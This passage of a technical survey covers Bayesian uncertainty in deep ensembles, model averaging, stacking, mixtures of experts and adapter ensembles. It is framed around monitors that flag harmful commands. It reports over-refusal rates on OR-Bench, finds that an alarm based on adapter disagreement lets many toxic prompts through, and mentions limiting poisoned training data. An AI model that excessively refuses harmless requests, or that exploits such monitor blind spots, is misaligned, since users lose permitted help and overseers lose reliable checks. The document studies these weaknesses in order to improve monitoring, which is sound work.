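*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports that the inventors of deep ensembles did not regard the method as truly Bayesian. The Bayesian interpretation came later and starts from weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights. Minimising the usual loss plus this penalty is the same as maximising ln p(D | w) + ln p(w) with a bell-curve prior, so each trained member is at a local peak of the posterior. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, therefore write an ensemble of K networks as an approximate posterior made of K infinitely narrow spikes, each with probability 1/K.

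An ensemble is attractive because its spikes lie at different solutions, whereas a mean-field approximation covers only the area around one. Separate training runs reach solutions that fit the data about equally well but can give different predictions on other inputs. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, gives a small example in which an ensemble beats simple variational inference because it covers several solutions.

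*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) goes further and treats deep ensembles as variational inference with a family of spikes, which are distributions whose standard deviation σ is zero. The KL penalty for a weight contains the term −½ ln σ², which becomes infinite as σ goes to zero. This infinity is the same for every spike, so one can drop it, which leaves ordinary training with weight decay. However, the dropped term is the one that keeps σ from shrinking to zero.

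*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further, arguing that ensembles average over an exact posterior under a prior learned from the data. This might work through the evidence p(D), which is the average likelihood under the prior. If any prior is allowed, the one with the highest evidence puts all its probability on the networks that fit best. Those networks have equal likelihoods, so the posterior equals the prior. The mathematics is correct, but a prior chosen this way excludes every network that fits slightly worse, including those whose different predictions would have signaled uncertainty about an unfamiliar command.

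*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* points out that deep ensembles do not directly minimise any distance to the true posterior under a prior fixed in advance, and do not reach it even with infinitely many members.

### What a plain ensemble leaves out

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, identify the missing part by writing both methods as attempts at one optimisation problem. The unknown is a whole distribution Q over weights, and the aim is to minimise

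L(Q) = E_Q[ℓ(w)] + λ D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the training loss, P is the prior, D measures how far Q is from P, and λ is the weight on D. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood of the data, D is the KL divergence and λ is 1, the best Q is the Bayesian posterior.

Variational inference restricts Q to a simple family. The other route leaves Q unrestricted and represents it by a collection of networks, which all move through the space of weights. With the KL divergence, each network repeatedly takes the step

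new w = w − η × slope of [ℓ(w) − λ ln p(w)] + √(2ηλ) × ε

where η is a small step size and ε is a fresh draw of bell-curve noise. Setting λ to zero removes both the prior and the noise and leaves ordinary gradient descent from several random starts, which is a deep ensemble.

A plain ensemble therefore lacks both the noise and the pull towards the prior. Weight decay restores the pull, so in practice the important thing missing is the noise. In a parabolic valley with curvature c, the noise keeps the networks spread around the bottom with variance 1/c, as in the exact posterior, while without it they all converge to the bottom.

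Wild and colleagues also consider the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that adds a force pushing apart networks with similar weights. Plain ensembles lack this repulsion too, although it is not part of the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Wild and colleagues prove that, with both repulsion and noise, the networks end up distributed according to the unique best Q, given unlimited members and training time.

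For plain ensembles, they prove that the chance of a member ending in a given valley of the loss equals the share of random starting points that lead there, which can differ from the valley's posterior probability. Suppose 60 percent of starts lead to valley A and 40 percent to valley B, but the total loss at the bottom of B is 5 nats higher. If the valleys are equally wide and the prior treats them alike, B has a posterior probability of 0.7 percent, but about 40 percent of a large ensemble's members end there. If networks in A give a command a 0.9 chance of being harmful and networks in B give it 0.2, the posterior predictive is 0.90 and the ensemble's prediction is 0.62.

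The two-weight monitor from the discussion of mean-field inference shows how much the starting weights matter. Its training data determine only the sum of the weights, so gradient descent without weight decay changes the sum and leaves the difference at its starting value. With weight decay, there is a single best solution and every member reaches it. The table assumes that the starting weights come from the prior.

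| Method | Variance for (1, 1), familiar | Variance for (1, −1), unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Mean-field | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble without weight decay | 0 | 3.8 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |

Without weight decay, the ensemble is correctly uncertain about the unfamiliar command, but only because of how the software drew the starting weights. Drawing them with a tenth of the variance would reduce the disagreement from 3.8 to 0.38. A deep network's loss has many minima, so the members of a deep ensemble still differ under weight decay, but how much they differ depends on the starting weights.

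Wild and colleagues tested all three versions on eight regression datasets, and none was consistently best. Plain ensembles scored best on three datasets, ensembles with noise on three, and ensembles with noise and repulsion on two. Wild and colleagues attribute this to having far fewer members than valleys. In a toy problem with 2,000 valleys and 20 members, 16 members were alone in their valleys, and noise and repulsion barely moved them. The theoretical advantage of adding noise or repulsion depends on having many members per valley, which would take too much compute for a large network.

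### Comparison with long Monte Carlo runs

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al.) uses very long Monte Carlo runs as a reference for the posterior and measures how close methods that need less compute come to it on CIFAR-10. The deep ensemble had 50 members, and the mean-field prediction averaged 50 draws. One measure was how often a method chose the same class as the reference. The other was total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over the images. The first row of the table compares one Monte Carlo run with the other two combined, which roughly indicates the best attainable score.

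| Method | Same class, clean images | Total variation, clean | Same class, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Monte Carlo run | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

On clean images, the ensemble closed about half of the gap between mean-field and the Monte Carlo runs on the first measure and a third on the second. That is a real advantage over mean-field, but it took 50 training runs. The best of the less compute-intensive sampling methods came closer to the Monte Carlo runs, with 92.7 percent on the first measure and 0.099 on the second. The ensemble was also more confident than the Monte Carlo runs.

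A closer approximation to the posterior can be less accurate. On the corrupted images, the ensemble was 77.0 percent accurate and the Monte Carlo reference 70.9 percent, so an ensemble closer to the posterior would have made more mistakes there.

The reference is itself uncertain because no test can prove that a Monte Carlo run has covered the whole posterior. The runs agreed well on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities, but the distributions of some individual weights clearly differed between runs. Other researchers have since questioned whether the runs fully explored the true posterior.

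The Monte Carlo runs also complicate the argument about separate peaks. With the same total computation, two or three runs did only slightly better than one, even though a single run is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions whose networks make quite different predictions. A deep ensemble may do better than one bell curve because it covers more of such a winding region, not because it finds peaks that other methods can't reach.

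### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

If an ensemble is a posterior with the local spread missing, adding that spread should improve it. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by replacing each member's single set of weights with a distribution around it. One method they used, SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights the network passes through. A second uses the curvature of the loss to fit a Gaussian to the last layer's weights only, and a third transforms that Gaussian into a more flexible distribution.

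They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and design, on images, film reviews and molecules, and built ensembles of up to 20. Their main measure was the log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, where higher is better. The results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are typical:

| Members | Log score, plain | Log score, SWAG | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG |
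|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

Giving a single network its own posterior helps a lot. With five members, an ensemble of Bayesian networks and a plain ensemble perform about equally well, and with 10 or 20 the plain ensemble is better. The same reversal appeared on nearly all the datasets. The main exception was the molecular data, where some Bayesian ensembles stayed slightly ahead. Bayesian ensembles still had a small advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

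The ECE columns suggest an explanation that Jordahn and colleagues also mention. Averaging lowers confidence, which helps when the members are overconfident. SWAG already corrects most of a single network's overconfidence, so averaging several SWAG networks probably makes the result underconfident. The plain ensemble seems to become underconfident too, since its ECE is lowest with two members and rises as more are added.

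Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simpler causes. Drawing more samples did not help, and when they fitted each member's share of the ensemble on held-out data, the shares came out almost exactly equal. Narrowing the members' distributions did help. All but one of the image-classifier ensembles they tested did better at some width smaller than the original. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat the plain ensemble, although the gain faded as the ensemble grew.

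These results don't show that the true posterior would do badly, because all three approximations are crude and Jordahn and colleagues tuned each member separately. But making ensembles more Bayesian in the obvious way made the larger ones worse, so the success of plain ensembles is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation than it seems.

### What disagreement adds to a single network's uncertainty

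For an alarm, the disagreement between ensemble members matters more than their average prediction. The usual intuition is that members agree where data constrain them and disagree where data are missing. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) tested this with 13 ensembles of five image classifiers each, measuring disagreement as the variance of the predicted probabilities, summed over the classes.

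Disagreement was higher on unfamiliar images, but so was the average uncertainty of the individual members. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average uncertainty, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. In these tests, disagreement added little information about unfamiliarity beyond the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues also showed that exact Bayesian inference does not have this limitation, so they advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

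The unfamiliar images showed the same kinds of objects as the training set, but were collected differently or degraded with blur and fog, so the result may not apply to entirely new kinds of input.

Disagreement between ensemble members, measured as the variance of their predictions, exactly equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging those predictions. The Brier score is the squared error summed over both classes. Suppose two members give a command probabilities of harm of 0.9 and 0.5, and the command is harmful. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The averaged prediction of 0.7 scores 0.18, an improvement of 0.08. The variance of the two predictions, summed over both classes, is also 0.08. The equality always holds, even if the command is harmless.

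Abe and colleagues then asked whether a bigger network improves on the same inputs as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four networks with one network about four times as wide that had practically the same Brier score. They measured how much each improved on a single small network for each image, and the two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. The larger network therefore also tended to do better where the small networks disagreed.

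### Why it tracks model size

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain this with a simplified network called a random-feature model. Its hidden units keep their random starting weights, and training changes only the output weights. The units' outputs are the features. With D features and N training examples, the model is overparameterised if D is larger than N, meaning that it can fit every example exactly. The argument runs as follows:

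1. Many settings of the output weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights.
2. As D grows, random differences between draws of the features average out. An infinitely wide model makes one fixed prediction, which depends only on the data and the type of feature.
3. At finite width, the prediction for a new input is this fixed prediction plus a random deviation. The deviation comes from the part of the new input's features that is uncorrelated with the features of the training examples.
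4. Dern and colleagues prove that the deviation averages to zero over draws of the features. An infinite ensemble of finite models therefore makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide model.
5. The variance among members is their average squared distance from the ensemble's mean. Since that mean is the infinitely wide model's prediction, the variance measures how far a member's prediction would be expected to move if its capacity grew without limit.

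The fourth step seems slightly too strong. With one training example, the prediction is the label times a ratio. The numerator sums each feature's value on the new input times its value on the training input, and the denominator sums the squared training values. Suppose the label is 1, each feature is 1 or √3 on the training input with equal probability, and its value on the new input is the cube of its training value. The infinitely wide model predicts 2.5. Models with two features predict 1, 2.5 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so their average prediction is 2.25. The gap shrinks as the models widen and is about 0.002 with 200 features, so the conclusion still holds as a close approximation.

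Capacity and missing data can still coincide. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, the variance among members is

variance = r² × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here r² is the exact posterior variance of a matching Bayesian model (a Gaussian process) at the new input, and ‖h‖² measures how complicated the fitted function is. The ensemble variance then ranks inputs in the same order as r², but it still has the wrong size. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 201 to 1,101 divides the ensemble variance by ten, although r² stays the same.

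Features from ordinary units such as ReLU do not meet this condition. When there are more training examples than input dimensions, a unit's summed inputs on those examples determine its weights, and so its output on any new input. In a test with six examples and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's variance and the Bayesian variance differed substantially in shape, so even the ranking of inputs by variance can be wrong.

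For a monitor, disagreement about a command therefore suggests that a bigger network might answer differently, not necessarily that the training data lacked such commands. If the infinitely wide model would be confidently wrong about a command, wider ensemble members will increasingly agree on the wrong answer.

The theory applies only partly to real networks. Real networks learn their features, and two members may learn different ones. They also start with random outputs rather than zero, so they can keep some of their initial differences where there are no data, as the two-weight ensemble does. Still, Dern and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks trained on 12,000 Californian housing records. Ensembles had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters. The gap between a large ensemble and a very wide network also narrowed once the members had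 enough capacity, though less sharply than in the simplified model.

### Disagreement between ever larger ensembles

If larger networks behave like ensembles, an ensemble of large networks is an ensemble of ensembles. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) shows how this affects disagreement among its members.

Take several groups of M independently trained networks and treat each group's averaged prediction as one member. By the law of large numbers, each average approaches the same limit as M grows, namely the mean prediction over all possible training runs. The groups then make identical predictions, and disagreement between identical predictions is zero. The individual networks may differ as much as ever, because total disagreement splits into two parts:

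disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As M grows, both the left side and the last term approach the disagreement of an infinitely large ensemble, so the term between them must go to zero.

Suppose four networks estimate a command's probability of harm as 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. Their disagreement is 0.637 nats. If we average each 0.99 with a 0.01, we get two pairs that both predict 0.5. The disagreement between the pairs is zero, because all 0.637 nats are now between the networks within each pair. Predictive entropy is 0.693 nats in both cases. Anyone who sees only the pairs' predictions would conclude that the command is inherently ambiguous, when the networks actually contradict each other.

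For two classes, if individual predictions have mean p and variance v, the disagreement between large groups of M members is roughly v / (2M p(1 − p)), so it falls in inverse proportion to group size. With p = 0.5 and v = 0.09, this is 0.018 nats for groups of 10 and 0.0018 nats for groups of 100.

Kirsch tested this on 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, in groupings that ranged from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them about unfamiliar photographs of house numbers became concentrated near zero, and detection of those photographs got somewhat worse. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showed the same collapse in a small regression problem, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

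Kirsch extends the argument from groups of networks to single wide networks by hypothesizing that a wide layer averages over many units much as an ensemble averages over its members. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits at different widths. Their average disagreement on pictures of clothing differed from that on digits by 0.188 nats at the original width and by 0.100 nats at 128 times that width. The AUROC for telling the two apart by disagreement still rose from 0.824 to 0.848. The scores shrank but kept their order, much as in the larger image classifiers of Christensen and colleagues, so here too a cut-off tuned on a small network would not suit a wide one.

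Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from inside one wide network. He searched for ten different subsets of its weights that each still classified digits well, and their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks. The search rewarded subsets for being different, so this match is weaker support than it appears. The original network's entropy also detected the clothing better than the predictive entropy of the ten subsets did.

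## What does a posterior over specialists and their mixture weights express?

The members of a deep ensemble can reasonably be weighted equally, but specialists may need unequal weights. A posterior over a set of specialists can express uncertainty either about which single model generated the data or about how large each model's share of the prediction should be. With a lot of data, these two posteriors can differ greatly. The first concentrates on one model, even if all the models are wrong and a combination would predict better.

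### Averaging that ends in a choice

The standard Bayesian formula, Bayesian model averaging, weights each model's prediction by the probability that this model generated all the data.

Suppose two monitors have equal priors, and the first gives the correct labels a log-likelihood that is 0.01 nats higher per example on average. This is like typically giving the right label a probability of 0.808 instead of 0.800. Over 1,000 examples, the difference adds up to 10 nats, which makes the posterior odds e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of the first monitor. The second monitor then has practically no influence on predictions, even for the commands it handles better.

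The winning model may also have won by chance. Suppose two wrong models are equally good overall, but the difference between their log-likelihoods on individual examples has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. After 1,000 examples, the difference between their total log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √1,000, or 15.8 nats. More than half the time, the odds will favour one of the models by more than 22,000 to 1. If one of the models were true, odds that high in favour of the other would occur with a probability of at most 1 in 22,000. The extreme confidence is therefore justified only if the true model is among the candidates.

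*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) responds to a benchmark study in which model averaging did worse than other ways of combining models. Minka argued that the result was unsurprising because model averaging is "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one model produced all the data, and it spreads weight across models only while there are too few data to tell which one did.

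Minka's example uses three overlapping circles. Points inside at least two of them belong to one class, and all other points belong to the other. Each circle is a model that classifies points by whether they are inside it. A majority vote of the three models is always right. The circles are not arranged quite symmetrically, so the topmost one fits slightly better. As the training set grows, model averaging moves its weight to that circle and becomes less accurate. With enough data, it would also move its weight from a model with a 20 percent error rate to one with 19.99 percent.

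### Learning the shares

Minka's remedy was to apply Bayes' rule to combinations of models. The posterior still narrows with more data, but around the best combination. A posterior probability of 0.5 for a monitor means that nobody yet knows whether it is the right one, whereas a share of 0.5 can be known precisely. If each of two specialists clearly accounts for half of 1,000 commands, the posterior for the first one's share has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

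Stacking is a common way to find good shares without a full posterior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it from single-number forecasts to whole probability distributions. The method has three steps:

1. Fit each model separately.
2. For each training example, compute the probability that each model would give to the correct answer if that example had been left out of its training.
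3. Choose the shares that maximise the average logarithm of the combined probability. Shares cannot be negative and must sum to one.

Leaving examples out stops a model from getting a large weight by memorising its training data. Refitting every model once per example would take too much computation, so Yao and colleagues approximate the refits by reweighting samples from a single fit of each model.

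They illustrate the difference with data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The candidate models are bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The curve at 3 has a higher log-likelihood than the one at 4, by an average of 0.1 nats per observation, so after 100 observations the odds in its favour are typically about 22,000 to 1. Model averaging therefore settles on the curve at 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08 nats. The best mixture gives roughly 60 percent of the weight to the curve at 3 and 40 percent to the one at 4, which reduces the divergence to about 0.01 nats.

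The mixture is still slightly wider than the true curve. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out more generally that weighted averages of predictions cannot reproduce every true distribution. For example, if every specialist gives a harmful command a probability of harm below 0.1, no choice of weights will raise the combined probability above 0.1.

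Stacking also handles near-duplicate models better than model averaging does. With 15 observations, the typical odds favoring the curve at 3 over the curve at 4 are only about 4.5 to 1. If every model has the same prior, five copies of the curve at 4 together outweigh the better model. Yao and colleagues found that such copies made model averaging worse and left stacking unchanged. Model averaging is also sensitive to the priors on each model's parameters. If a parameter's prior is already very wide, making it ten times wider divides that model's posterior probability by about ten but hardly changes its predictions.

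Stacking's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. Yao and colleagues found their leave-one-out estimates poor when there were fewer than five examples per parameter, as is the case for most large networks. A held-out set avoids this problem because only the shares have to be learned from it, but shares learned on familiar commands are best only for familiar commands.

### Why fixed shares cannot flag an input

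A posterior over fixed shares does not depend on the input, so its entropy is the same for a routine command and for one unlike anything in training. The posterior also affects the prediction only through its mean. Suppose monitor A gives a command a 0.9 chance of being harmful and monitor B gives it 0.2. If A's share has a posterior mean of 0.7, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, whether the posterior is narrow or wide.

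One could instead measure how much the combined probability varies over the posterior. If A's share has a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07. This figure varies between commands only because the gap between the two monitors' probabilities varies. When both monitors give 0.01 to an unfamiliar command, the standard deviation is zero.

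*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the shares depend on the input. In the simplest version, each category of input has its own shares. A common prior pulls these towards an overall average, most strongly in categories with few examples. A category with no examples gets a wide posterior based on the others, so here the uncertainty about the shares does reflect a lack of data. But the combined prediction again uses only the mean shares, so a safety system would have to monitor the posterior spread of the shares separately. This monitoring would detect only the kinds of novelty that the designers had encoded as categories or other features.

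### The variational mixture of experts

A mixture of experts uses a router, or gate, to set each expert's share for each input. *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Experts* (Waterhouse, MacKay and Robinson, 1995) gave an early variational treatment. In its model, the experts are linear functions, and the gate converts one linear score per expert into shares that sum to one. The model assumes that a single expert generated each data point, but different points can come from different experts, whereas model averaging assumes that one model accounts for all the data.

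The approximate posterior treats five groups of unknowns as independent of each other: the experts' weights, the gate's weights, the assignment of data points to experts, the noise levels and the widths of the priors. Training updates one group at a time while holding the others fixed, which lowers the variational free energy (the negative of the evidence lower bound). The approximation keeps the correlations among each expert's own weights, so it is less drastic than treating every weight as independent.

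For a new input, the variance of the combined prediction is

variance = Σ gⱼ(σⱼ² + yⱼ²) − (Σ gⱼyⱼ)²

Here gⱼ is the share of expert j, yⱼ is its prediction, and σⱼ² is its variance, which includes noise and uncertainty about the expert's weights. If two experts predict 2 and 6, each with variance 1, equal shares give a total variance of 5, of which 4 comes from their disagreement. With shares of 0.99 and 0.01, the total is only 1.16. The total variance can therefore be small even when the experts disagree, if the gate assigns one of them a share close to 1.

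The gate can become overconfident far from the training data because its scores are linear. If two experts' scores differ by 1 at some input, they differ by 5 at an input five times as far out in the same direction, ignoring any constant term. The higher-scoring expert's share rises from 73 to 99.3 percent, though no training example supports the change. Averaging over the uncertainty in the gate's weights lowers the share at the distant input to about 95 percent if the standard deviation of the score difference is half its mean. Each linear expert's variance also grows with distance, which makes the system more cautious, but a neural expert's variance isn't guaranteed to grow this way.

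Waterhouse and colleagues tested the method on yearly sunspot counts, using 209 training examples and a hierarchy of experts with 4,992 parameters. Maximum-likelihood training overfitted badly. Its normalised squared error was 0.162 for 1921 to 1955 and 0.41 for 1956 to 1979, compared with 0.089 and 0.26 for the Bayesian version. However, an ordinary mixture of seven experts that stopped training early did about as well as the Bayesian version, with errors of 0.089 and 0.27. These errors measure forecast accuracy and don't show whether the stated uncertainty was right.

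The more recent *Composing Non-Conjugate Factor Graphs with Closed-Form Variational Inference* (Lukashchuk, Yemets and colleagues, 2026) does score the uncertainty. It combines five neural forecasters with two that always predict a fixed low or high value, and tests the combination on five standard time-series datasets. In the static version, each forecaster has one precision (one divided by its error variance), and in the dynamic versions the precision depends on recent history. The static version was a strong baseline and sometimes matched or beat the best single forecaster. On one dataset, the dynamic versions had the lowest squared error at every forecast length and much better log scores than the static version. Mixtures with ordinary trained gates sometimes had competitive squared errors, but their log scores were often not finite, which Lukashchuk and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

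Their model, unlike that of Waterhouse and colleagues, treats the forecasts as independent noisy measurements of the same quantity. Two forecasts of 2 and 6, each with a known error variance of 1, combine into a forecast of 4 with variance 0.5. Two forecasts of 4 give the same result, so when the error variances are known, disagreement between the forecasts does not affect the stated uncertainty. Seven forecasts with error variance 1 have a combined variance of 1/7, which is far too small if all seven make the same mistake.

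### Scoring the combination instead of its members

Another approach keeps the penalty for moving away from the prior but changes the loss. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the loss on each example is −ln p(y | x) averaged over Q, the distribution of models, so every model has to do well on its own.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, average the models' predictions before taking the logarithm, so a model can get a high weight by predicting well where the others predict badly. They describe each model's weight as roughly the fraction of the data it explains best.

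In one of their examples, a regression coefficient switches randomly between +2 and −2 from one observation to the next. The best single value for an ordinary Gaussian regression is 0, which describes none of the observations, and its posterior becomes more certain of that value with more data. The predictively oriented posterior can recover both values in equal proportions.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their posterior predicts better on average than the ordinary posterior whenever some mixture of the models beats every single model. If one model is exactly right, the two posteriors predict about equally well. If some mixture matches the true process, the predictions also become calibrated as the data grow, so 95 percent prediction sets contain the outcome about 95 percent of the time. Calibration generally fails if no mixture matches the process. The calibration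 result covers only new data from the same process as the training data, so predictions on unfamiliar inputs may not be calibrated.

These posteriors are also harder to compute, because a model's weight depends on what the other models already explain. Until recently, the main method with theoretical guarantees moved a whole population of models at once. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density can be calculated one point at a time, which lets researchers use many standard sampling methods.

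### Between one generalist and several specialists

Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, connect the ordinary and the predictively oriented objectives with a number α between 0 and 1. The loss on one example is

loss = −(1/α) ln E_Q[p(y | x)^α]

where E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. As α goes to 0, this becomes the ordinary average of the models' individual losses. At α = 1 it is the loss of their averaged prediction. For a fixed Q, raising α never increases the loss, and it lowers the loss most where the models differ.

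Their example has two observations and three models. The generalist gives each correct answer a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives the first correct answer 0.9 and the second 0.01, and the other specialist does the reverse. The generalist has the highest likelihood of the three, 0.3² = 0.09, compared with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for each specialist. But an equal mixture of the specialists gives each correct answer 0.455, more than the generalist's 0.3.

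With equal priors and a prior penalty of weight 1, solving their equations gives these posteriors:

| α | Generalist | Each specialist | Averaged probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The specialists overtake the generalist when 0.9^α + 0.01^α exceeds 2 × 0.3^α, which happens once α rises above about 0.56. More data widen the contrast. With ten copies of each observation, the ordinary posterior favours the generalist over each specialist by ten billion to one, whereas at α = 1 the two specialists share practically all the weight.

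Cordero-Encinar and colleagues also work out the value of α above which a posterior concentrated on one model becomes unstable. This threshold is the smallest ratio, across all directions, of the average curvature of the loss to the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. If the model is correct, the two are equal and the threshold is 1, so the posterior has no tendency to spread when α is below 1. Conflict in the data lowers the threshold.

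In their regression example, inputs run from −1 to 1, and a fraction ε of the data with positive inputs follows a line whose slope differs by a. With noise variance σ², the threshold is 5σ² / (5σ² + 3ε(1 − ε)a²), which is about 0.43 for σ = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 5. Above the threshold, the posterior begins to spread, but only in the direction that affects predictions for positive inputs.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call this spread epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind would not remove it, because the two lines would still conflict. The spread is also exactly zero at x = −10, far outside the training range on the other side, so it cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs there.

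### Training adapters to specialise

To apply this to language models, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues train several adapters on one frozen model. For each training example, every adapter computes the probability p of the whole correct response. An adapter's responsibility for the example is its p^α divided by the sum of p^α over all adapters, and training multiplies the adapter's usual update by this responsibility. Adapters that already do well on an example therefore learn more from it, unless α = 0, when all adapters learn equally.

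The effect is stronger for long responses. If one adapter is better than another by only 0.02 nats per token, the difference over 200 tokens is 4 nats. The ratio of their responsibilities is then 55 to 1 at α = 1 and 7 to 1 at α = 0.5, so intermediate values of α keep small per-token differences from giving one adapter nearly all the responsibility.

The same mechanism can confine the effect of poisoned training data to the few adapters that fit it. If an adapter's loss on a poisoned example is 5 nats higher than the best adapter's, then at α = 0.8 it receives less than 2 percent of the usual update. However, the poisoned adapters remain in the ensemble, and if there are eight adapters, each still contributes an eighth of every prediction.

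In practice, the method is further from a posterior than the theory suggests. The KL penalty is infinite for a handful of fixed adapters, as it is for the spikes of a deep ensemble, so the experiments instead use a penalty that acts like weight decay. The adapters' diversity then depends on their random starting weights and, to a lesser extent, on randomness in training.

The first experiment trained eight adapters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with three base models of up to about 8 billion parameters. At α = 0 the adapters performed alike. At α = 0.8 they specialised, mainly by improving on questions the base model had answered wrongly.

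Cordero-Encinar and colleagues measured this specialisation on test questions using responsibilities, which can only be computed with the correct answer. A deployed system has neither the answer nor a gate to choose the right specialist, so it averages all the adapters equally and makes little use of that specialist's knowledge. If one adapter gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the other seven guess uniformly among four options, the average is (0.9 + 7 × 0.25)/8 = 0.33.

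### Disagreement about refusals

The second experiment tested whether adapters disagree when a request is contested. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues trained ten adapters on pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other, and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. Its hard prompts are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, so refusing them is a mistake. Each adapter answered every prompt 12 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. The table gives the mean refusal rate, with the variance between adapters in brackets.

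| Base model | α | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0.029 (0.006) | 0.232 (0.054) | 0.662 (0.050) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 0.024 (0.005) | 0.297 (0.118) | 0.653 (0.052) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 | 0.004 (0.0003) | 0.142 (0.045) | 0.281 (0.020) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.8 | 0.003 (0.0001) | 0.189 (0.096) | 0.256 (0.022) |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0 | 0.005 (0.00001) | 0.446 (0.060) | 0.678 (0.047) |
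| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.8 | 0.003 (0.00001) | 0.485 (0.141) | 0.719 (0.046) |

Raising α to 0.8 more than doubled the variance on hard prompts in all three models and barely changed it elsewhere. Having only 12 answers per prompt would add at most about 0.02, which is too little to explain the increase. So high disagreement does identify requests on the boundary between helpfulness and caution, and a system could send those to a person. Raising α also led to more mistaken refusals, with the mean refusal rate on hard prompts rising by 4 to 7 percentage points.

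The toxic prompts matter more for a safety alarm. At α = 0.8, the Qwen adapters refused only 26 percent of them, yet the variance was 0.022, less than a quarter of its value on the harmless hard prompts. The adapters mostly agreed with one another in complying with the toxic prompts. An alarm based on their disagreement would send the hard prompts to a reviewer first and let many of the toxic ones through. In the other two models, the variance on toxic prompts was also less than half its value on hard ones.

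Cordero-Encinar and colleagues acknowledge that when every adapter handles an input badly, none stands out and the responsibilities stay nearly equal. During training, they can identify such examples by the high loss for all adapters, and they suggest abstaining, filtering the data or adding another model. A deployed system cannot compute that loss because it requires the correct answer, so the system would need a separate check on the input that does not depend on the specialists disagreeing.

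## Does variational routing among experts calibrate language models?

Li and Wicker's variational router makes a language model much better calibrated on multiple-choice questions like those in its training set. But cruder ways of adding noise to the routing achieve much of this gain, and Li and Wicker did not compare their method with rescaling the model's answer probabilities. The router's variance helps to detect questions from distant fields, but nothing in the training objective encourages it to be high wherever data are missing.

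### How a layer chooses its experts

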